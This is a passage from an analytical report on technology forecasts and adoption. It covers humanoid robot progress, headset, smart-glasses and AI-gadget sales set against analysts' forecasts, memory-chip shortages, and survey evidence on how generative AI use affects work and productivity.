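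According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate of Figure's previous model with half as much data for adapting to the chores. The earlier model reached that rate only at a site where Figure had trained it. This improvement matters for a mass-market product because no company could afford to collect training data in every customer's home.

A 56% success rate is far too low for a household that wants to leave the robot alone. If that figure applied to tidying 14 toys, with each toy an independent attempt, the robot would have handled each one correctly about 96% of the time (0.96^14 ≈ 0.56). Finishing the chore 99 times in 100 would require about 99.93% per toy, so the failure rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold, from about 4% to 0.07%. Figure had trained the robot on only three chores, all of them elsewhere, so the test doesn't show that it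 could learn a new one on arrival.

Longer chores have been harder. The winning team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household activities, scored 26%, even with partial credit. Robots have done better at repeating a familiar job. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a model trained partly on its own practice had made espresso drinks for a full day, and that this training had more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks. But a café robot can practise with the same machine every day, while a household robot has to handle whatever objects its owners leave out.

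### The dispute over dexterity

Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies were collecting the wrong data. He said that before computers learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from huge numbers of examples, engineers had spent decades finding ways to record and compress sound and pictures while keeping what people need to perceive. Nobody had done the same for touch. A video of someone buttoning a shirt doesn't record the forces on the fingertips, so he expected a robot trained on such videos to miss much of the skill.

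Brooks also considers full-size walking robots dangerous to stand near, because they use a lot of energy to keep their balance and can hit someone hard if they fall. A robot twice as tall has roughly eight times the mass, so the safety of a small robot at a trade fair is weak evidence that one tall enough to reach a kitchen cupboard would be safe. He expects that in fifteen years the successful "humanoids" will have wheels and specialised hands or grippers. Brooks has a commercial interest in this prediction, since he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but IDC also forecasts that sales of wheeled humanoids will grow about 120% a year until 2030, faster than sales of full-size walking ones.

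Figure's result is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, because training on video raised success sixfold. Physical Intelligence also found that human video helped, and its model gained more from the video when it had already trained on more varied robot data. When the task was sorting eggs by colour, adding robot data beyond about 60% of the dataset helped only if the company also added human video.

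Neither result shows that video is enough for fine work. A robot needs only a rough grip to pick up a soft toy or spread a duvet, and nothing breaks if it squeezes too hard. Threading a needle or washing a wine glass would be a much better test of Brooks's claim.

The companies have been adding touch sensors to their robots' hands. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that 1X announced hands with touch sensors and force control in July 2026. Figure's current robot has touch sensors and a camera in each palm, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes it picking out single pills and pushing exact volumes from a syringe. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink sells a hand with sensors over its whole surface and has made more than 15,000 hands of various kinds. These products support Brooks's view that touch matters, but they weaken his forecast, because he expected companies to fail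 by neglecting it.

Companies are also closing the data gap faster than it might seem. Contributors to Index film themselves with phones and wearable cameras, and Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that they add about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 2,100 years of video per year. At that rate Figure would need almost half a century to collect 100,000 years, but a robot may not need as much video as a language model needs text. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Their data could include forces as well as pictures, but Tesla has to build thousands of robots before it knows whether they will be useful.

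### Falling prices and Chinese factories

Falling prices are the optimists' best evidence. In *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024), Goldman Sachs reported that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen by about 40% in a year, partly because of cheaper components. Its analysts had expected a fall of 15–20%. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller model at $5,900 in 2025, and PrimeBOT's robots now start at about half the price of that smaller model. Anyone who expected humanoids to remain as expensive as ASIMO was badly wrong, although these robots differ in size and ability, so their prices don't measure how much cheaper an equivalent machine has become.

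China's manufacturing base explains much of the fall. Robot makers there can buy motors, gears, batteries and sensors from suppliers that already serve carmakers and electronics companies. Tesla has said that the lack of an established supply chain for humanoids makes Optimus its hardest product to scale up, but it has also turned to Chinese parts makers. IDC forecasts that world shipments will exceed 510,000 in 2030. Reaching that level from Counterpoint's projection of 50,000 for 2026 would require growth of about 79% a year, well below the present rate.

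The results of 2025 and 2026 therefore favour the optimists on how quickly robots can learn to cope with new places and how cheaply factories can build them. They favour Brooks on hands and on useful work, since Musk still names the hand as the main hardware problem and few buyers rely on humanoids for physical labour. In January 2026 Brooks forecast that robot hands in practical use would remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. Progress on useful work depends largely on how fast failure rates fall. If the failure rate per toy in Figure's test halved every year, the robot would reach 99% on that chore in about six years, or about three if the rate fell by three-quarters every year.

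## Case history: headsets, glasses and AI gadgets

Analysts' sales forecasts for headsets were wrong by larger factors than most of the dates promised for robots and cars. Headsets and smart glasses should be easier to bring to market than robots, because they don't need robotic hands and their makers can buy many parts from phone makers' existing suppliers. The products worked and reached the shops, but far fewer people wanted them than analysts expected.

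### Headset forecasts and headset sales

In March 2017 the market research firm IDC forecast that companies would ship 99.4 million virtual reality (VR) and augmented reality (AR) headsets in 2021, up from 10.1 million in 2016 (*Worldwide augmented and virtual reality headset market expected to grow*, 2017). By September it had cut the forecast to 81.2 million (*Virtual reality headsets expected to drive near term growth*, 2017). IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* reports that companies actually shipped 11.2 million. The first forecast was almost nine times the actual figure, even though 2021, during the pandemic, was an unusually good year for shipments.

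The 2016 figure was a poor base for a forecast. Many of the headsets counted that year were cheap holders such as Samsung's Gear VR, which used a phone as the screen and sometimes came free with a new Samsung phone. By 2021 most buyers chose Meta's Quest 2, a complete computer. The market therefore improved more than the flat total suggests, but it did not grow tenfold.

IDC then made a similar error about 2026. In March 2022 it expected shipments to pass 50 million in 2026, but in December IDC (2022) cut this forecast to 35.1 million. IDC (2025) expected shipments to grow 87% in 2026, enough to pass the 2021 peak.

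| IDC's forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4 million headsets in 2021 | March 2017 | 11.2 million |
| 81.2 million in 2021 | September 2017 | 11.2 million |
| Growth of 46.9% in 2022 | March 2022 | A fall of 20.9%, to 8.8 million |
| More than 50 million in 2026 | March 2022 | Probably about 7 million |
| 35.1 million in 2026 | December 2022 | Probably about 7 million |
| More than 11.2 million in 2026 | June 2025 | Probably about 7 million |

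The estimate for 2026 is rough. Companies shipped about 1.05 million devices in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* reports that this was 20.1% fewer than in the first quarter, so the half-year total was about 2.4 million. If Christmas sales make the second half twice as large as the first, the full-year total will be about 7 million. IDC now expects growth of only 9.5% in 2026, followed by 78.6% in 2027.

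Those totals also include glasses with displays, which are growing. Shipments of VR and mixed reality headsets alone fell 23.3% in the second quarter of 2026. *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026) reports that Meta's Quest shipments had already fallen 42.3% in 2025, and mentions supply problems and weak demand from anyone but keen gamers. Analysts had often named Apple's entry as a reason to expect growth. Its Vision Pro went on sale in 2024 at $3,499, but IDC's market shares imply that Apple shipped only about 13,500 headsets in the second quarter of 2026.

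Revenue forecasts were worse. IDC's *Worldwide Revenues for Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Reach $162 Billion* (2016) projected that total for 2020. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Deliver Strong Growth* (2020) put 2020 spending at just over $12 billion, less than a thirteenth of the forecast.

Other firms had published similar numbers. The consultancy Digi-Capital expected $150 billion by 2020 (Gaudiosi, 2015, *How augmented reality and virtual reality will generate $150 billion in revenue*). Nine months later it lowered this to $120 billion because consumer AR looked likely to start a year late (Advanced Television, 2016, *VR revenue could be $120bn by 2020*). ABI Research (2015) forecast about $100 billion for AR alone, and 21 million pairs of AR glasses in 2020. IDC's growth rate for 2021 implies that companies shipped fewer than 6 million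 AR and VR headsets combined in 2020. The agreement among these forecasts was little evidence that any of them was right, because the analysts were all looking at the same excitement and the same few months of sales.

### The metaverse

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and promised a "metaverse" of shared virtual worlds where people would meet, work and shop. Mark Zuckerberg hoped it would reach a billion people within a decade. In February 2022 Gartner predicted that a quarter of the world's people would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026.

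A quarter of the world is about two billion people. Gartner's definition didn't require a headset, so online games could count on a generous reading. Roblox, one of the largest gaming platforms, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025. Even if all of them stayed for an hour, reaching two billion would take more than a dozen platforms of that size with no users in common.

In the release that forecast 50 million headsets, an IDC analyst wrote that the metaverse was driving hype and investment, but that IDC didn't expect this "frothy behavior" to affect headset sales soon. If 2026 ends as expected, the forecast will still have been at least seven times too high. Recognising the hype evidently didn't help IDC estimate how many people would buy a headset once it had passed. Meta could spend heavily to find those buyers, and its headset and glasses division lost more than $70 billion between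 2021 and 2025.

### Segways, 3D television and spoken searches

Older consumer products failed for various reasons. When Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, in December 2001, he told *Time* that he expected to make 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. The company sold about 140,000 in nearly two decades, which is what it would have made in 14 weeks at that rate. The Segway cost about $5,000 and was too heavy to carry upstairs. People did want small electric vehicles, however, and the Chinese company that bought Segway in 2015 has sold millions of much cheaper electric scooters.

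Google Glass put a small display and a camera on the wearer's face. The first buyers paid $1,500 in 2013, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. Glass had a short battery life and few uses, and some bars banned it because customers feared that wearers were filming them.

Sales of 3D televisions were a misleading measure of demand for 3D. Manufacturers added 3D to tens of millions of sets after the success of the film *Avatar*, so shipments were high, but many buyers had just wanted a good television. The BBC found that about half of British homes with a 3D set watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but only about 5% watched the BBC's Christmas programmes that way. The BBC suspended its 3D programmes in 2013, and the last large manufacturers dropped the feature in 2017.

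Many marketing presentations repeated the forecast that half of all searches would be spoken by 2020, usually citing the research firm comScore. Rebecca Sentance of the marketing publication Econsultancy traced it to a 2014 interview in *Fast Company* with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng had said that in five years at least half of searches would be through images or speech. As others repeated the remark, they dropped the images, moved the date from 2019 to 2020 and credited comScore. Search companies don't regularly publish the share of spoken searches, so nobody can score either version properly. An audit of old forecasts needs to start with the original wording, because the popular version may not match what any forecaster said.

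### A pin and an orange box

The first gadgets built around the new language models came out in 2024. Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, had raised more than $230 million to develop the AI Pin, a badge that answered spoken questions, took photographs and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month.

Humane's AI Pin was slow, often gave wrong answers and tended to overheat. The reviewer Marques Brownlee called it the worst product he had ever reviewed. Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 in a year, according to The New York Times. The Verge reported that between May and August 2024 customers returned more pins than they bought, leaving only about 7,000 that had not been returned. In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million. Ten days later Humane shut down the servers the pins relied on, and the pins stopped working.

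Rabbit's R1, a small orange box with a screen, cost $199 and needed no subscription. Rabbit said the device would operate apps for its owner, for example to order a taxi or a meal. The company would have been happy to sell 500 on the first day, and it sold 10,000. Total sales reached about 100,000. At launch, the R1 worked with only four services, and not reliably. In September 2024 Rabbit's founder told *Fast Company* that about 5,000 people were using it daily, or one buyer in 20. Rabbit survived and kept improving the software, but the early orders had shown only that many people were willing to spend $199 out of curiosity.

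Soon after the R1's launch, journalists at Android Authority got its software running on an ordinary Android phone, which gave buyers reason to ask why they needed a separate device.

### What a new device has to beat

Most people who could afford an AI gadget already have a phone that runs the same AI. The phone also has a good screen and a data plan, and they already carry it. To win customers, a new device therefore has to do something the phone does badly, often enough that people will pay for the device, charge it and carry it around.

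In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware company founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they would ship 100 million devices faster than any company had shipped 100 million of anything new. For comparison, Meta's Quest 2 headset took two and a half years to sell an estimated 20 million units.

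OpenAI said in a court filing that it would not deliver the device before the end of February 2027 and had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, MacRumors reported. The original goal was the end of 2026, so the delay ratio, measured from May 2025, is at least 1.1. That is small for this industry, but the final ratio could be much higher because the new date is only the earliest possible one.

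Reports of what the device is have changed too. Early leaks described something pocket-sized and screen-free. In February 2026, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report that it would be a speaker that learns about its users and their surroundings. By July, Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) described a speaker that also had a battery and parts that move on their own. Entrevue's *After the iPhone, Jony Ive Prepares a Screenless AI* gives a price of $300 to $400. OpenAI has not confirmed these details.

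Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod, thinks OpenAI needs its own hardware because Apple won't let it collect enough information from the iPhone's cameras, microphones and other sensors. An assistant that knows more about its user's situation can give better answers. Altman disagrees about the motive, saying that AI needs a new kind of device because people designed today's computers for human eyes. He considers it silly for a computer to draw a screen that an AI then has to read. GSMinfo's *«Батько iPod» пояснив, навіщо OpenAI разом із Джоні Айвом створює гаджет* reports both views.

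Fadell's explanation gives OpenAI a stronger reason to sell the device than it gives anyone to buy it. Customers would have to notice the better answers and accept a camera in the room. A phone maker could address much of Altman's point about efficiency by giving AI direct access to apps. OpenAI may be preparing for that possibility. ChannelNews' *Claims Open AI Looking To Sell 30M Jony Ive Designed Smartphones* describes unconfirmed supply-chain reports of an OpenAI phone, with shipments of 30 million over two years. A phone could replace the one people already carry, so OpenAI wouldn't have to persuade them to carry a second device, but it would have to compete directly with Apple and Samsung.

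### Glasses that people wear

Smart glasses have done much better than pins and boxes. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that companies shipped 2.7 million pairs without displays in 2024 and about 2.25 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Most were Ray-Ban and Oakley models that Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. These models have a camera, speakers, microphones and an AI assistant.

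The glasses need a connected phone, as Computer Weekly's *XR market rewriting its own rules as smart glasses use surges* (2026) notes, so they don't compete with it and can do without some expensive parts. They also have uses that don't require AI, so a poor answer from the assistant doesn't make them useless. A parent can film a child with both hands free, a runner can listen to music without earphones, and either can wear them as sunglasses.

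Meta's first Ray-Ban smart glasses, the Ray-Ban Stories, were a failure. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs by February 2023 and that fewer than a tenth of buyers still used them regularly. A cautious forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the product had no future. Its successor, with a better camera and sound, went on sale in October 2023 and sold 2 million pairs by February 2025. Meta and EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, according to UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026).

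Some forecasts were too low. In March 2025 Counterpoint Research (2025) forecast that shipments of AR glasses would grow by more than 30% a year through 2026. Shipments grew 108% in 2025, according to its *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker*. But the AR glasses that ABI Research imagined in 2015 are still uncommon. IDC counted about 505,000 pairs with displays in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about 2 million a year, so ABI's forecast of 21 million already has a delay ratio of at least 2.2.

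Smart glasses also still sell in small numbers. People bought 1.27 billion phones in 2025, about 180 for every pair of glasses that Meta and EssilorLuxottica sold. UploadVR estimates that the two companies had sold around 9 million pairs since October 2023, less than half as many as the Quest 2 sold over a similar period. Quest sales later collapsed, so early sales on this scale don't guarantee a mass market.

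Growth has already slowed. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which include a hearing product, rose 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *EssilorLuxottica Q3 Revenue Rises 9%* (RTTNews, 2026). *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* (Lo Nostro, 2026) reports that sales of the Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year. In China, the research firm RUNTO cut its 2026 forecast for smart glasses from 2.58 million to between 2.05 and 2.15 million (IT之家, *洛图科技：2026 年第三季度中国智能眼镜市场均价 1542 元，同比下降 16.2%*, 2026). Customers may be waiting for Google's glasses, due by the end of the year, or the keenest buyers may already have a pair.

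### Why the trackers disagree

Research firms disagree on how fast the AI glasses market is growing. Counterpoint estimates that shipments rose 263% year over year in the first half of 2026 (Tang, 2026), while Omdia's figure is less than half that (Omdia, 2026). IDC's quarterly numbers imply an even lower rate.

| Firm | Growth on the first half of 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | 263% | AI glasses, 96% of them without displays |
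| Omdia | 127% | AI glasses, including display models with no camera or speakers |
| IDC | About 93% | Glasses without displays, including audio models |

Definitions can produce gaps like these even when everyone counts correctly. If sales of camera glasses rise from 1 million to 3 million while sales of older audio glasses stay at 1 million, a firm that counts only camera glasses reports 200% growth, while one that counts both reports 100% because its total rises from 2 million to 4 million. Something like this happened in China, where shipments of audio and camera glasses fell 35.4% in the second quarter while display glasses more than doubled.

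But definitions can't explain the whole gap between Counterpoint and Omdia. Counterpoint says Meta's own shipments rose 260%, according to *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). Omdia counts 4.2 million pairs shipped in the first half of 2026, 3.4 million of them from Meta. If Meta's shipments had grown 260% to 3.4 million, they would have been about 0.94 million a year earlier. Omdia's figures imply a total of 1.85 million for that earlier period, which would leave 0.91 million for Meta's rivals, more than the 0.79 million they sold in the first half of 2026. Yet Omdia says the rivals helped the market grow. The two firms must disagree about how many glasses Meta shipped, at least in 2025.

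Trackers have disagreed even on whether headset shipments rose or fell. Counterpoint reported that VR shipments fell 12% in 2024, while IDC (2025) reported that AR and VR shipments together rose 10%. Phones are much easier to count. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 255.3 million shipments for the third quarter of 2026, and Omdia (2026) gives 254.7 million, a difference of about 0.2%. A forecaster should choose one tracker and one definition before predicting sales of a new product. Otherwise, a prediction that sales of AI glasses would triple in a year could be right by Counterpoint's count and wrong by Omdia's.

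### AI's demand for memory chips

Phones, headsets and glasses need memory chips, which AI data centres are buying in very large numbers. AI orders and multi-year contracts now take up roughly half of memory makers' available capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose 47% for working memory and 63% for storage chips.

IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012. It expects the average price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. These increases overstate how much more a given model will cost, because cheap phones are a shrinking share of sales. IDC assumes the major brands will raise prices by 10–30% (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

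Poorer buyers suffer most. Companies shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, but IDC expects only about 180 million in 2027, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). Shipments to Africa fell 39% in the third quarter of 2026, and Omdia says some buyers in low-income markets had to settle for basic phones. Inflation and weak currencies contributed, but both firms blame rising component costs for much of the decline.

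The growth of AI is therefore slowing the spread of smartphones, the devices on which most people would use it. Someone who already has a smartphone loses little by keeping it another year, because the AI runs in a data centre. A first-time buyer who can no longer afford one may have no access to AI.

Rising component costs also affect new kinds of device. Meta raised the prices of two Quest headsets in April 2026 because of memory costs, and IDC expects expensive components to remain a risk for headsets and glasses beyond 2027. These products are the most vulnerable to higher prices because customers can easily do without them.

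Analysts didn't foresee how long the shortage would last. In February 2026 IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to grow 1.9% in 2027, but it now expects them to fall 12.6%. Counterpoint expects a fall of only 6% that year. IDC has also revised a forecast upwards. It now expects shipments to fall 14% in 2026, less than the 16.7% that *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast in August. These differences are much smaller than the ninefold error on headsets, because analysts know roughly how many people want a phone.

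IDC does not expect the memory chip shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and thinks even the new factories due that year will supply AI and servers first. If OpenAI's speaker ships in 2027, it will need memory chips during a shortage to which OpenAI's own data centres are contributing.

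## How far AI has entered everyday life and work

People can try chatbots for free on phones they already own, so AI software should spread much faster than new machines, and it has, measured by the number of users. But surveys show a much smaller change in how people spend their working hours, and economists have so far found only small effects on jobs and output.

### One survey, five rates

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly ask a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The results below come from their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

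| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

AI adoption is 62% or 6%, depending on the measure. Averaged over all employees, including those who never use AI, the last two rows come to about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved in a 40-hour week. The share of work hours in which people use AI will reach about 11% by mid-2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 17% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The median expert forecast for that year is 18%.

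Other surveys give different numbers, partly because they cover different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) found in February that 49% of adults ever use a chatbot, while Bick's team found 58% using generative AI that quarter. Unlike Bick's team, Pew included people aged 65 and over, only 23% of whom use chatbots. Without them, Pew's figure rises to about 56%.

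Daily use is less certain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that a quarter of AI users use it every day. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 24% of all adults use chatbots daily, or about half of the users in its survey. Findings on whether use for work is growing also conflict. According to the Stanford lab, Gallup and Bick's team both found it still rising towards 50%, but Hartley and colleagues found it falling.

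The lab also reports that nearly 90% of users use AI every week. If that applies to the 61.8%, about 55% of working-age Americans were weekly users three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. That counts as mass adoption because it is more than half, though including older people would probably bring the share slightly below half. Weekly use for work, at 39%, is still below half.

Pew asked the roughly half of adults who don't use chatbots whether they expected to start. Only 5% thought it extremely or very likely that they would use one within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If exactly those people started, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%. The most common major reason for not using chatbots was lack of interest, which 60% of non-users gave, while 29% said they didn't know how to use one. Simpler products would therefore attract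 only some non-users.

Some workers use AI in most occupations, but majority use is much less common. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. That share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and fewer than 3% of job tasks.

### Why company surveys range from 18% to 86%

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey period that ended on 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September, based on the spending records of firms that use Ramp, a corporate card and expenses company. These firms are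 probably keener on new software than the average firm.

The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three estimates of AI use in late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted it, as TechInformed reports. All three could be right because they measure different things. In a hypothetical town, nine shops have five workers each and don't use AI, while one company has 455 workers, 200 of whom use it. Ten per cent of the town's firms use AI, 40% of its workers use it, and 91% work at a firm that does.

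*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. The share of firms is lower because most American firms are small. Among the firms using AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, most often in sales and marketing.

Small changes in survey wording can also affect the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", which seemed to exclude drafting an email. It then asked about "any" business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that the rate for firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 12% before the change to around 30% soon after. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super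 intelligence" because of an executive order, and the overall rate barely moved, from 24.6% to 24.2%.

Willison also revisits a chart, published by the investment firm Apollo in September 2025, that appeared to show AI use by large companies falling. Anyone who used the chart to forecast a decline in use was wrong. On the broader question, the rate for those companies had climbed to 40.7% by October 2026.

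The highest adoption figure comes from a sample of enthusiasts. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of surveyed small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

The Census Bureau asks companies whether they expect to use AI within six months, and *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these forecasts with what happened. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a short period. In late 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

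The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* finds that forecasts of firms' AI use were off by no more than 2 percentage points on average. An error of that size was large in 2023, when only about 4% of firms used AI, but small by 2026. Within those three years the forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they don't support a general rule that adoption falls short of forecasts.

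### What people do with it

AI companies can see what their customers type, so they don't have to rely on people's memory as surveys do. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. People using it for work are more than twice as likely as other users to have it produce something, such as an edited text or a piece of code. Outside work, people mostly ask it questions. In mid-2025, more than 70% of messages from individual accounts were unrelated to paid work.

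Anthropic's Claude has more professional users. Anthropic (2026) reports that about 35% of conversations are personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests peak at 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. These patterns suggest that AI has become a habit for many users.

Logs cover only the people who use the product, and some of the companies' measures are skewed towards those who keep using it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after joining. But the calculation leaves out anyone who sent no messages in the first four weeks, and it shows little about how many people stop using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, however, understates use at work because it excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex.

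Anthropic also asked about 9,700 regular users how much of their work AI could do without them. More than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within 12 months, or by spring 2027. About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, so their forecast won't apply to the whole workforce even if they are right about their own jobs.

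### Faster than the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, compared how widely technologies were used three years after their first mass-market product. At that point, about 55% of working-age Americans used generative AI. The figure was about 30% for the internet, counting from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and about 20% for the personal computer, counting from IBM's 1981 model.

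A different start date would not close the gap. Several companies sold home computers from 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look even slower. But the comparison favors AI because ChatGPT's first users already had the equipment they needed. An IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, and early internet users needed a computer and a modem.

The difference was smaller at work. In an earlier paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that by late 2024 workers had taken up generative AI about as fast as the personal computer, with very similar patterns by education and occupation. Computers took many years to show up clearly in productivity figures, so adopting AI at a similar pace doesn't guarantee a quick economic effect.

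### Earnings, jobs and output

The most careful study of chatbots' effect on wages comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They matched the answers to government records of earnings and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time.

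That is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which mainly answered questions and drafted text, but weaker evidence about the agents of 2026, which can work alone for hours.

AI may already have reduced employment among young Americans. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young Danes, as Karger and colleagues note, but it was not concentrated in the firms that had adopted AI. If AI had caused the decline directly, we would expect it to be concentrated there. Some other change in demand for young workers may be responsible.

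Call centres are a more likely case of displacement. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) put worldwide call centre employment at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But the timing does not prove AI was the cause, and the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the decline, 5.3% in nearly three years is slow for a job that consists largely of conversation.

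Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The Census working paper likewise found AI-related job cuts in only 2% of firms.

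Building AI has so far had a clearer effect on the economy than using it. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data-centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports. Spending prompted by higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

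In 2025, Bick's team reached a more hopeful conclusion, calculating that the time workers reported saving with AI could have raised productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's launch. This estimate relies on workers knowing how much time AI saves them. The team also found that productivity had grown faster in industries that reported saving more time, but this correlation might have other causes, since industries that adopt AI early also tend to invest in other technology.

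### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial by METR, which tests AI systems, is a reason to doubt that assumption. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed on each one.

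The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Outside economists and AI researchers had forecast savings of nearly 40%. The trial was small, and the programmers knew their code so well that AI had less to offer them than it would a newcomer.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, found that programmers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Because programmers were reluctant to work without AI, METR could no longer measure its usefulness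 in the same way.

### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In November 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

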